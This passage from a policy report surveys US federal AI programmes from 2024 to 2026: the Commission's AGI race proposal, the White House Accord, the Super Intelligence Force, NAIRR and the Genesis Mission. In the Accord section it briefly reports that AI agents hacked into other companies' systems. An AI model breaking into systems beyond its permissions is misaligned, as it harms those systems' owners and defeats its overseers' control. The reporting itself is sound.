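The reported plan was for several military programmes rather than a single national effort to build AGI, and it left much of the oversight to industry. Its military focus and deference to companies were some way from Aschenbrenner's idea of a government-led effort, and further still from Schneier's transparent agency running its own models. Trump's actions in office were closer to the reported plan than to either idea.

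### The Commission's first recommendation

Congress created the bipartisan US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. The commission made 32 recommendations in its annual report of 19 November 2024. In the first, it asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, quotes the recommendation in *questions unasked and unanswered*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

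The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (quoted in MeriTalk). These are two different thresholds, because a system could match ordinary people in every domain and still do worse than the best mathematician or general. The commissioners did not say which threshold would end the race.

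They proposed two main means. Congress would give the executive branch funding and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Agencies usually depend on annual appropriations, so a multiyear contract gives a company more confidence to build. The Pentagon would give AI development a "DX rating", the higher of its two priority ratings under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

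The money would therefore go to private firms, including the kinds of company whose market power worried the advocates of public AI. The recommendation does not include a public computer, a public model, or a right of access for researchers or small businesses. The commissioners also did not give a specific investment strategy or say who would own the resulting AGI. Only two of the four questions therefore have answers: the purpose is to win a race, and contractors would train the frontier models.

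A DX rating could also have crowded out civic programmes, even if Congress had not cut their budgets. A university that ordered the same scarce chips for a shared research computer would have waited behind the rated contracts.

### Ball, Lovely and a commissioner's defence

Ball wrote that the Commission was well respected in Washington and that little else in the long report had caught his attention. He objected that the commissioners had neither asked nor answered the important questions, and the essay takes its title from that objection. His epigraph, a passage from *A World Undone*, G. J. Meyer's history of the First World War, suggests what kind of race he had in mind. The recommendation does leave a lot open, including what the government would do with AGI once it had it and how Beijing would respond to a declared American race.

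The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the commissioners had shown very little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, so a declared American programme might start such a race. Coverage of the report gives his complaint some support. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commissioners found that the United States led in building robust AI models, while China was pursuing many state-led and seemingly private efforts to develop advanced ones. Those efforts show that China wants strong AI, but Chinese evidence is needed to establish whether Beijing also has a state programme aimed at AGI.

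Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was also a senior adviser to the head of Palantir, a large defence software company, defended the idea to Reuters. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes him as saying "We've seen throughout history" that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This would be a reason to worry if China were racing, but it does not answer Lovely, because the quoted remark does not address what China is doing.

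### What Congress did

Congress does not appear to have acted on the recommendation by December 2026. The evidence is indirect, but the agenda of the incoming Congress suggests what members thought AI legislation was for. The Democrats won both houses in the November midterm elections. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* listed measures that might attract both parties: better security for model weights, tighter export controls, whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and possibly "kill switches". These measures would constrain private companies or China, and none would fund a government AGI programme.

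Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, shares Aschenbrenner's fear of espionage. He thinks it entirely possible that China can steal weights from American companies and so has fuller access to frontier models than the US government does. This fear led Aschenbrenner to call for a state project in 2024, but Wiblin wants a law requiring companies to fix the problem before they train more powerful systems. He doubts that even a strong regulatory bill could survive a presidential veto.

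Some of the proposed controls would let a state stop a frontier model without being able to build one. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) is a partisan piece, but it cites Reuters as reporting that senators from both parties had begun negotiating before the election over a power to block the release of unsafe models. Companies could challenge a refusal in court. The piece also mentions a House bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order AI products shut down, and a plan by Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, for a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories and order a pause.

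The executive branch may have already shown this. According to the same piece, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two of its new models. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. If the account is right, the federal government took a frontier model off the market within hours on security grounds, with no public stake in the company.

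### The Accord

Trump has mostly asked AI companies to govern themselves. His order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* attributes American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and his refusal to burden it with regulation. It also recognises that advanced AI raises new national security considerations that require agencies to coordinate.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, so the accord lacked two of the three big cloud companies.

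The one-page text sets out four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks them from outside.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what is wrong.

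According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government does not appoint a common auditor, and the Accord prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards, which might one day enter laws or regulations. The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Writing for Axios, Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

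Aschenbrenner had predicted that a frightening demonstration would push the government into taking over. By the time of the signing, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which comes close to one of his examples. Trump responded with a voluntary agreement among rivals, who still compete with one another. Aschenbrenner's forecast has not failed yet, since the latest start date he gave for the Project is 2028, but at least one warning of the kind he described has not led to a government takeover.

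The Accord's name is misleading. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications where the law allows, and orders work on a federal definition. The US government now uses the term for ordinary AI, so a federal "super intelligence" programme need not involve systems much smarter than humans.

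### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton in charge of it. Clayton had become Director of National Intelligence, the head of the US intelligence community, two months earlier. He is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

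The Super Intelligence Force has the tasks of an interagency committee, although its name and leader suggest a military programme. It must consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and coordinate the federal effort to keep the lead in AI. It has 120 days to report on the risks, the opportunities and the role the government should play, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that it will look at how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks and other incidents. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* makes clear that the Force is not an AI research laboratory, and Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* describes it as different from a conventional regulator.

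The security purpose is still explicit. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," and the Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Public interest groups get a hearing but no vote, and nobody has promised them computing time. Aschenbrenner might recognise the language and the choice of an intelligence chief, but the Force does not include the laboratory, the merged companies or the trillions of dollars he described.

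The Justice Department has since set up a task force whose duties include being the department's main contact with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum dated 13 October that assigns the task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and to protect American technology from misuse by foreign states and criminals. The task force includes the FBI and the department's National Security Division, and its law enforcement work benefits a private industry.

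None of these documents gives a federal agency the job of training a frontier model. The Pentagon buys its models, as its dispute with Anthropic showed. The nearest civilian candidate is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes as a platform for scientific discovery that joins government supercomputers with government data. The government has not announced a programme to train a frontier model, but a classified one could exist without appearing in these announcements.

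### Shares in the laboratories

The more serious moves towards state ownership in 2026 were proposals for the government to take equity in AI companies. On 5 June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to go further, and Anthropic did not take part. In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Altman was suggesting each of the leading companies give the government a 5 per cent stake.

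OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, at which a 5 per cent stake would be worth $70 billion. That is more than ninety times the $750 million ceiling on the Defense Production Act fund that Dodge hoped to use for a public cloud. The proposals would give citizens a share of the profits, but not access to the models or a say in how their owners run them. Congress could choose to spend the money on public computing.

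A government stake need not bring control. Trump's usual example, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, is Intel, where the government bought about 9.9 per cent for $8.9 billion in 2025 without taking a board seat. A similar holding would not turn OpenAI into a state frontier project. A "golden share", such as the one the government holds in US Steel, could come closer because it usually carries a veto over certain decisions.

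The administration has been inconsistent about government involvement in AI companies. On 16 September, Michael said he hoped the government would neither nationalise them nor take part-ownership, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. "We don't want government to get in the middle," he said, but within three weeks he was one of the leaders of the Force. Trump later told *TIME* magazine that he would not nationalise the leading laboratories, but said "I might" about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Italian news site TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

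Nvidia shows how much influence a government can have over a company without owning shares in it. In late November its board reinstated Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct. The White House had reportedly lobbied hard for him. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that Trump then said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in the company, though he had not raised the idea with Nvidia or made a decision. If the account of the lobbying is accurate, the President helped choose who runs the main supplier of AI chips, a kind of state direction that a register of shareholdings would not record.

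A few people outside government wanted full nationalisation. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives were at stake. The comparison with weapons comes from Aschenbrenner, and the complaint about oligarchs resembles the case for public AI. Adam Thierer argued the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He observed that every major revolution in information technology has brought calls for central control or ownership in the name of safety, security or sharing wealth. This is a fair historical point, but it doesn't settle whether some of those calls were right. No one in the administration visibly supported nationalisation, and the President had ruled it out.

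### Separate origins

The calls for a Manhattan Project did not grow out of the movement for public AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how to organise and protect such a programme, traces the idea to the Silicon Valley AI scene, where people had discussed it for years before Aschenbrenner's essay took it to a wider public in June 2024 and the Commission made it a formal recommendation. The paper followed a year of work on the question and is sympathetic to deeper government involvement, but there was no obvious reason for it to leave out an origin in public AI.

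The dates fit this account. Aschenbrenner published before Mozilla and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator did, and he mentioned a public cloud only to reject it. Schneier and Sanders had published in 2023, but nothing in Aschenbrenner's chapter or the Commission's first recommendation resembles their federal models for small businesses and nonprofits. The Commission's programme would have worked through contracts with the companies that the civic writers wanted to counterbalance. Neither call started from an existing civic body, so nobody converted one or gave one a security mission.

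Both groups believe that a handful of private companies should not control a technology this powerful, so an idea could pass from one to the other. The most likely route is the paper by Sitaraman and Pascal. They published after Aschenbrenner and before the Commission, and the classified facility they propose for any superintelligence resembles his secure site. If the commissioners borrowed from the paper, they left out most of its public half and all of its regulation.

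## The National AI Research Resource

The "public cloud" for academics that Aschenbrenner dismissed resembles a project the US government had already started. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) offers computing time, data and models to researchers, teachers and students who could not otherwise afford them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, leads it. NAIRR is the main federal attempt at civic AI infrastructure, and it has run long enough to check for mission drift.

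### The task force's plan

The NAIRR began in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of its annual defence authorisation act. That is weak evidence of a military purpose, because members routinely attach unrelated measures to the defence act. The 2020 law required NSF to convene a task force of 12 members, drawn equally from academia, government and private organisations. The task force held 11 public meetings and published its plan in January 2023.

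The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) described an "access divide" in which only well-resourced companies and universities had the data and computing power needed for work at the frontier of AI. This narrowed both the range of people in the field and the ideas they pursued. The task force wanted the NAIRR to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve research capacity and advance trustworthy AI, while protecting privacy and civil rights.

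In its 2023 final report, the National AI Research Resource Task Force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computers, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million. Each round would last six years, and a new one would start every two years to keep the equipment current. An independent operating body would need a further $55 million to $65 million a year. A steering committee of federal agencies would set the direction, with advice from boards for users, science, technology and ethics.

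The plan was large for academic computing but small compared with a private cluster like xAI's. The task force wanted computing time for many smaller users and some machines powerful enough to train "resource-intensive" models, but those models would belong to researchers' own projects. It did not propose that the government build a frontier model.

### What the pilot offers

The task force had suggested a pilot to get resources to researchers sooner. President Biden ordered one in October 2023, and NSF launched it in January 2024. The pilot continued after Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

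Researchers apply through the pilot's website with a short proposal explaining the project and the resources it needs. Successful applicants receive time on a particular system, or credits with a cloud company, usually for a year. They do not receive money, so they still have to fund salaries from other sources. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing tools, describes a monthly allocation cycle separate from NSF's grant competitions.

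The pilot draws on federally funded supercomputers, commercial cloud services, datasets, trained models and classroom tools. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) counted 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, including nonprofits, contributing in kind. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, 2026). At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software over two years, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits.

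NSF's announcements give no total for donations or for computing capacity, so the companies' share is unclear. Donated resources also cost the public some money. *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research* (Bruch 2024) describes an NSF award that paid for staff to help pilot researchers use Nvidia's cloud platform. The arrangement gives academics quick access to good equipment, and Nvidia benefits because researchers learn to use its products. It does little to make the government independent of its suppliers, which was Sitaraman and Pascal's objection to the pilot.

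Demand has grown steadily. After 18 months, the pilot had connected more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the figure was about 900, in all 50 states, after two and a half years. NSF reports over 800 research projects and over 25 private-sector partners.

The Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the pilot for research that needs privacy protection, such as a hospital team training a model on patients' records. "Secure" here refers to privacy rather than defence. The NAIRR Task Force had planned two zones, one following open-science practices and the other consisting of secure enclaves (closed systems with strict controls on users and data) for legally protected information.

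The same controls would suit a security agency, and the Energy Department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so NAIRR Secure is the easiest place to add a defence mission alongside the civic one. The task force's plan includes no such mission, though, and a security-cleared project would differ from a medical one in purpose as well as security.

### An operations center without computers

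On 1 September 2026, NSF announced a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had recommended building a "lean and sustainable" operation, so two administrations with very different AI policies have now backed the project.

The center will run a single national portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and gradually take over functions from the pilot. NSF barred it from using the award to do research, buy or operate the main hardware, or run competitions to choose new resources. The NAIRR is therefore mostly a coordinating service that matches researchers with other organizations' machines.

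The award is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought the operating body would need. The comparison is slightly unfair because separately funded teams still carry out parts of the pilot. But no award on the scale of the $750 million rounds has followed the task force's report.

The Texas center will also lead an NSF computing facility that NAIRR users are to share. Its main planned machine, Horizon, will have about 4,000 Nvidia GPUs, compared with 100,000 in xAI's first cluster. Horizon could train useful research models but is unlikely to match a leading private laboratory.

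The award does not make the NAIRR permanent, contrary to the headline on Granted's post. NSF made continued funding depend on its priorities, the center's performance and the money available, with a review after 24 months. MeriTalk noted in September 2026 that the pilot still lacked permanent status.

NSF has turned to the states and private donors for more computing power. Its State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs programme, announced in August 2026, offers $100 million for up to 10 regional consortia. The federal money pays for coordination, technical staff and training, and NSF expects universities, states, companies and philanthropists to supply the computers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that regional partners could together reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone, though a federal programme with a large enough budget could.

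### The CREATE AI Act

The NAIRR has operated for almost three years without a law of its own. Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker and Republican senators Todd Young and Mike Rounds introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023 to establish it in law. The relevant committees in both chambers approved the bill in 2024, which made it ready for floor action, according to Axios (2024). Congress did not pass it before the session ended.

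Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced a new House version in March 2025. LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) lists 26 Democratic sponsors and nine Republicans. The four senators reintroduced their version on 29 April 2026, and on 25 June the House Science Committee approved the House bill 29 to 0. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) quotes Obernolte repeating the civic argument the task force had made three years earlier, with his worry that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors by large companies".

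The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act* (2026), would give NSF a year to establish the NAIRR formally and would place a management office for it inside the agency. Its main terms are these:

- **Users.** Researchers, educators and students based in the United States could apply if they belonged to a university, a nonprofit, a federal agency, a federally funded research centre or a small business with federal funding. People working for certain foreign governments, including China's, could not.
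- **Cost.** Some access would have to be free, and the office could charge certain users the cost of what they used.
- **Openness.** NSF would publish an annual progress report, and the office would encourage users to release their software as open source.
- **Money.** The bill authorises no particular sum.

The list of users could allow security work. The Pentagon is a federal agency, and several federally funded research centres do weapons research, so their staff could apply if they had a "demonstrable mission-need". The bill doesn't cap the share of time that government users may take. It requires fees to be set so that the NAIRR's primary purpose stays research, but this doesn't exclude defence research.

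The bill is popular, but it could be combined with a more contentious one. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI package in June 2026, then split it into 11 bills so that fewer committees would have to consider each. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the bills that cleared the Science Committee had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte suggested that Congress could recombine the bills for a vote in December, which would tie the NAIRR to a proposal to override some state AI laws, the most disputed part of the package.

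In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the safety bill and might go ahead without him. Neither chamber appears to have passed the CREATE AI Act by early December. If it does not pass before 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time, in a Congress where Democrats, who have supported it in larger numbers, control both chambers.

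### Did the argument change?

The 2026 sponsors gave different reasons for the same bill. Young said, "The United States cannot cede leadership in AI development to China" (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). Heinrich spoke of "truly democratizing access to AI", though he also mentioned the nation's competitive edge. Rounds said the bill would help carry out Trump's AI Action Plan. Booker wanted to keep a few large companies from shaping AI research alone.

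National security was already part of the case for the resource in 2023, although Young's statement seems to shift the argument from access, the focus of the task force's report, to rivalry with China. Anna Eshoo, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, said that year that wider access would maintain American leadership in frontier AI and "bolster our national security", according to ExecutiveGov. In a statement released by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2023), a supporter whom the Office of Senator Cory Booker identifies as NSF director Sethuraman Panchanathan connected AI's growing role in national defence with the need to "democratize access". Panchanathan had also co-signed the letter presenting the task force's report, and that letter ends with a hope for American "leadership on the world stage".

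Heinrich's argument has also barely changed. The fact sheet from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, promises free or low-cost access and contrasts academics' needs with the tens of billions of dollars that Google and Meta invest each year. The sponsors have always offered one reason to people who worry about companies and another to people who worry about China. They may have changed how prominently they use the second, but a handful of press statements is not enough to measure that.

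NSF's own goals have changed more clearly:

| Task force, 2023 | NSF's call for an operations center, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Spur innovation | Accelerate AI discovery and innovation |
| Increase diversity of talent | Expand the AI workforce and train the next generation |
| Improve capacity | Increase capacity, integration and use of public and private resources |
| Advance trustworthy AI | Advance AI interpretability, security and trust |

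The diversity goal has become a workforce goal, in line with the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes. The call adds "security", but the word most likely refers to the security of AI systems, since it appears next to interpretability (the study of how models work inside). The call also opens with the aim of "unchallenged U.S. leadership", which is stronger than anything in the 2023 summary.

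Some of the civic safeguards have weakened too. The task force wanted an ethics board to help screen projects for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. The 2026 Senate bill has no such board. It provides for an advisory committee on NSF's computing office but exempts that committee from the law that normally opens federal advisory committees to the public. These changes make the NAIRR a little less accountable than its designers intended, but no more military.

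### CalCompute and Empire AI

Two states have tried something similar. California's CalCompute is a planned public cloud. State Senator Scott Wiener first included it in an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The law calls for a consortium inside a state agency, with seats for universities, labour organisations and public-interest groups, to design a computing cluster that would widen access and support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The design is due by 1 January 2027, but the consortium's work depends on funding from the legislature, so in December 2026 CalCompute was at most a plan.

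Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's Empire AI in January 2024 as a partnership with more than $400 million in funding, of which the state would provide up to $275 million. A consortium of public and private universities governs it together with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. Its first machine began operating at the University at Buffalo later that year. Its stated purpose is responsible AI research for the public good, but researchers get access through the member institutions, and in that respect it is less public than the NAIRR. A researcher at a small college in Ohio, for example, can apply to the NAIRR but has no right to use Empire AI.

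Neither state gave its project a security mission. Empire AI shows that a government willing to spend and able to find partners could fund civic computing at the scale of hundreds of millions of dollars. NSF's regional hubs follow much the same model, with far less public money in each.

### Whether it is too small to matter

Judged by the four questions, the NAIRR still looks like the civic project its founders described. Its purpose is to provide access for research and education. Its users are overwhelmingly outside the security agencies, as far as NSF's published descriptions show. It answers to NSF, and through it to Congress, though no statute yet requires it to publish an annual report. It trains no frontier models, and its operations center may not do research.

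The NAIRR may have avoided drift only because it had nothing worth taking. A defence secretary who wanted to convert it would find a portal, some support staff and a set of promises from companies. The valuable federal machines belong to other institutions, and a security programme could claim time on those without touching the NAIRR. Its record of avoiding drift is therefore weak evidence that a large, publicly owned AI computer would stay civic.

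Whether the NAIRR is too small depends on its purpose. It has been useful to several hundred research teams, and a student with a few thousand hours on a good GPU can do work that was impossible on a laptop. But it does little to counterbalance the AI companies, which is what Schneier and the Public AI Network wanted from public AI. It offers the public no model or service, and several of those companies are its donors. It also can't give outside scientists the means to train and study a frontier model, one of the uses Sitaraman and Pascal had in mind for public computing.

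The NAIRR does fit Streeck and Thelen's narrower sense of drift, since the frontier has moved away from it. If the computing used in leading training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it grew more than a hundredfold between the task force's report and the operations center. The budget that the task force thought adequate in 2023 never arrived, and it would now buy a much smaller share of the computing that a leading training run uses.

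A security programme cannot have caused most of this shortfall by crowding out the plan, because Congress had already left the plan without its $2.6 billion in 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The mission could still put pressure on the resource. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the operations center, described it as aligned with the Genesis Mission, according to Bruch, and NSF says that its regional hubs also support the mission.

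## The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the US government's largest public AI programme for science. The Energy Department runs it, partly on its own supercomputers, and most of the projects it has announced are civilian. But Donald Trump compared it to the Manhattan Project when he launched it, and national security has been one of its aims from the start. This makes it harder to classify than the NAIRR, which has never had a security mission.

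### FASST, the earlier proposal

In July 2024 Joe Biden's Energy Department proposed a similar programme, FASST, which Mozilla later asked it to make "public" by default. The department planned to prepare its laboratories' data for training, build larger AI computers, and develop models for science, energy and national security. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress did not pass it.

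The second S in FASST stood for "Security", so a successor with a security mission would not have drifted from FASST's original mission. Trump did not mention FASST when he launched the Genesis Mission, but he gave the work to the same department, with the same laboratories and much the same plan for data, computers and models.

### The order of 24 November 2025

In the founding order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump described America as "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", which he credited as a basis for the Energy Department and its national laboratories. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the mission to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo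 program.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the Genesis Mission resembled the growth of American science after 1945, which Vannevar Bush had planned for Franklin Roosevelt. In *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026), the historian Patrick McCray compared the letters that Roosevelt and Trump sent to their advisers. He said that Trump's letter had little like Roosevelt's explicit call for a war against disease, and that the administration put much more emphasis on getting ahead.

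The Manhattan Project comparison is looser than the one the US-China Commission made in 2024. The commissioners wanted a race to AGI, but the order does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Manhattan Project also had a single product, and its leaders could tell when they had built it. The Energy Department's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, and it would be hard to tell when that had happened. McKenzie noted that the order also did not commit any money.

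Trump instructed the Energy Secretary to build and run an American Science and Security Platform. It must provide, as far as practicable:

- supercomputers and secure cloud services that can handle large-scale model training;
- AI agents and other software for exploring designs and automating research;
- simulation and prediction tools;
- foundation models for particular sciences;
- secure access to government, open, proprietary and synthetic datasets;
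- robotic laboratories and production tools that AI systems can direct.

The Secretary had 60 days to propose at least 20 national challenges for the Platform. The order named six fields to cover, including biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials and semiconductors, but not weapons. The department now groups the challenges under five themes, one of which is national security.

### Who gets in, and who gets told

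Nobody has a general right to use the Platform. Participating government agencies use it for the listed challenges. Outside researchers enter through a partnership agreement, a fellowship or a research award, and the Secretary must apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to them. Outside collaborators must also follow strict data and cybersecurity rules, including classification and export controls. A biologist whose question is not on the list would have a better chance at the NAIRR, where researchers propose their own projects.

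The order leaves ownership open. It requires the department to write policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the Mission produces, including inventions from experiments that AI systems direct, and to protect trade secrets. It also calls for partnerships that "maximize public benefit". The Public AI Network wanted more, since one of its three tests was protection against private owners later restricting access.

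The Secretary has to report to the President every year on the Platform's status, its users, its scientific results and its dealings with companies. The first report was due on 24 November 2026. The order does not require the Secretary to publish it or send it to Congress.

Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the Mission, has argued for more openness than that. The day after the launch, he and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in *Science* that researchers using AI should make their data, methods and code available for public scrutiny, and that funders should foster open-source models. If Gil still holds this view, it probably makes the programme more open in practice, but a successor could abandon that approach without changing the order.

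### The weapons laboratories

The Energy Department is also responsible for America's nuclear warheads. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees three of the 17 national laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The order lists "production plants, and national security sites" among the resources the Mission will bring together. It also refers to the Platform's "national security and competitiveness mission" and requires the Platform to meet classification standards, so the design included a classified side.

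It is hard to establish how much the weapons laboratories do. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that 16 national laboratories were participating in July 2026, so at least two of the three must be taking part. But the department combines projects led by civilian and NNSA laboratories in a single figure. No weapons laboratory leads any of the 12 larger projects it announced in October. Some of that work, such as Fermilab's project to design microchips that survive high radiation, could still interest weapons designers, although the department also mentions space and extreme cold.

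The weapons programme hardly needs the Mission's money. In its bill for 2027, the House Appropriations Committee set aside $22.07 billion for weapons activities, compared with $8.525 billion for the whole Office of Science, which funds most of the department's basic research.

The Pentagon may matter more. At a summit on the Mission in July, defence officials said they were "on track" to commit over $200 million from the 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion after that, according to the American Institute of Physics. If the $5 billion that federal agencies have together pledged includes both sums, the Pentagon accounts for roughly 30% of it. A reader who looked only at the Energy Department's list of projects would underestimate the security branch.

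### The first year

In December 2025 the department made its first awards, worth over $320 million and partly funded by Trump's tax law of that year. They included the American Science Cloud, which would host AI models and scientific data and distribute them to the broader research community, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The cloud is the part of the programme closest to public AI.

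A consortium for companies, universities and other partners followed in February 2026, and the department also opened a $293 million competition for research teams. E&E News' *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* reported over 5,000 applications. On 22 July the department chose 278 of them, about one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. But companies make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions and universities 142, partly because the rules required large teams to include a private partner. The biggest project, at $60 million over three years, uses AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

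On 8 October the department announced 12 larger "Phase II" awards, worth $159 million in all, and six more small ones, which it said brought the total to 297 projects. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, citing *Science News*, put the department's first-year spending at $434 million and reported that most of the grants were small and lasted nine months. Few of the July projects will therefore have had time to produce much by the Mission's first anniversary.

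Industry has pledged far more than the department has awarded. Members of the consortium had promised over $800 million by the July summit. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Anthropic and Google also contributed. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* put the total at $2.5 billion in late November, when the consortium had grown to around 70 members.

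These contributions are mostly computing credits, model access, and tokens (the units AI companies use to meter usage). A credit probably costs its donor less than its face value, and it can be spent only on that donor's services. Sitaraman and Pascal's objection to the NAIRR pilot therefore also applies to the Genesis Mission, which relies on gifts from several of the same companies at a much larger scale.

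About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. Much of this may not be new money. On the day of the announcement, Kratsios also said that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Agencies with shrinking budgets can hardly find billions for AI without taking some from other research.

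### Its own models and borrowed ones

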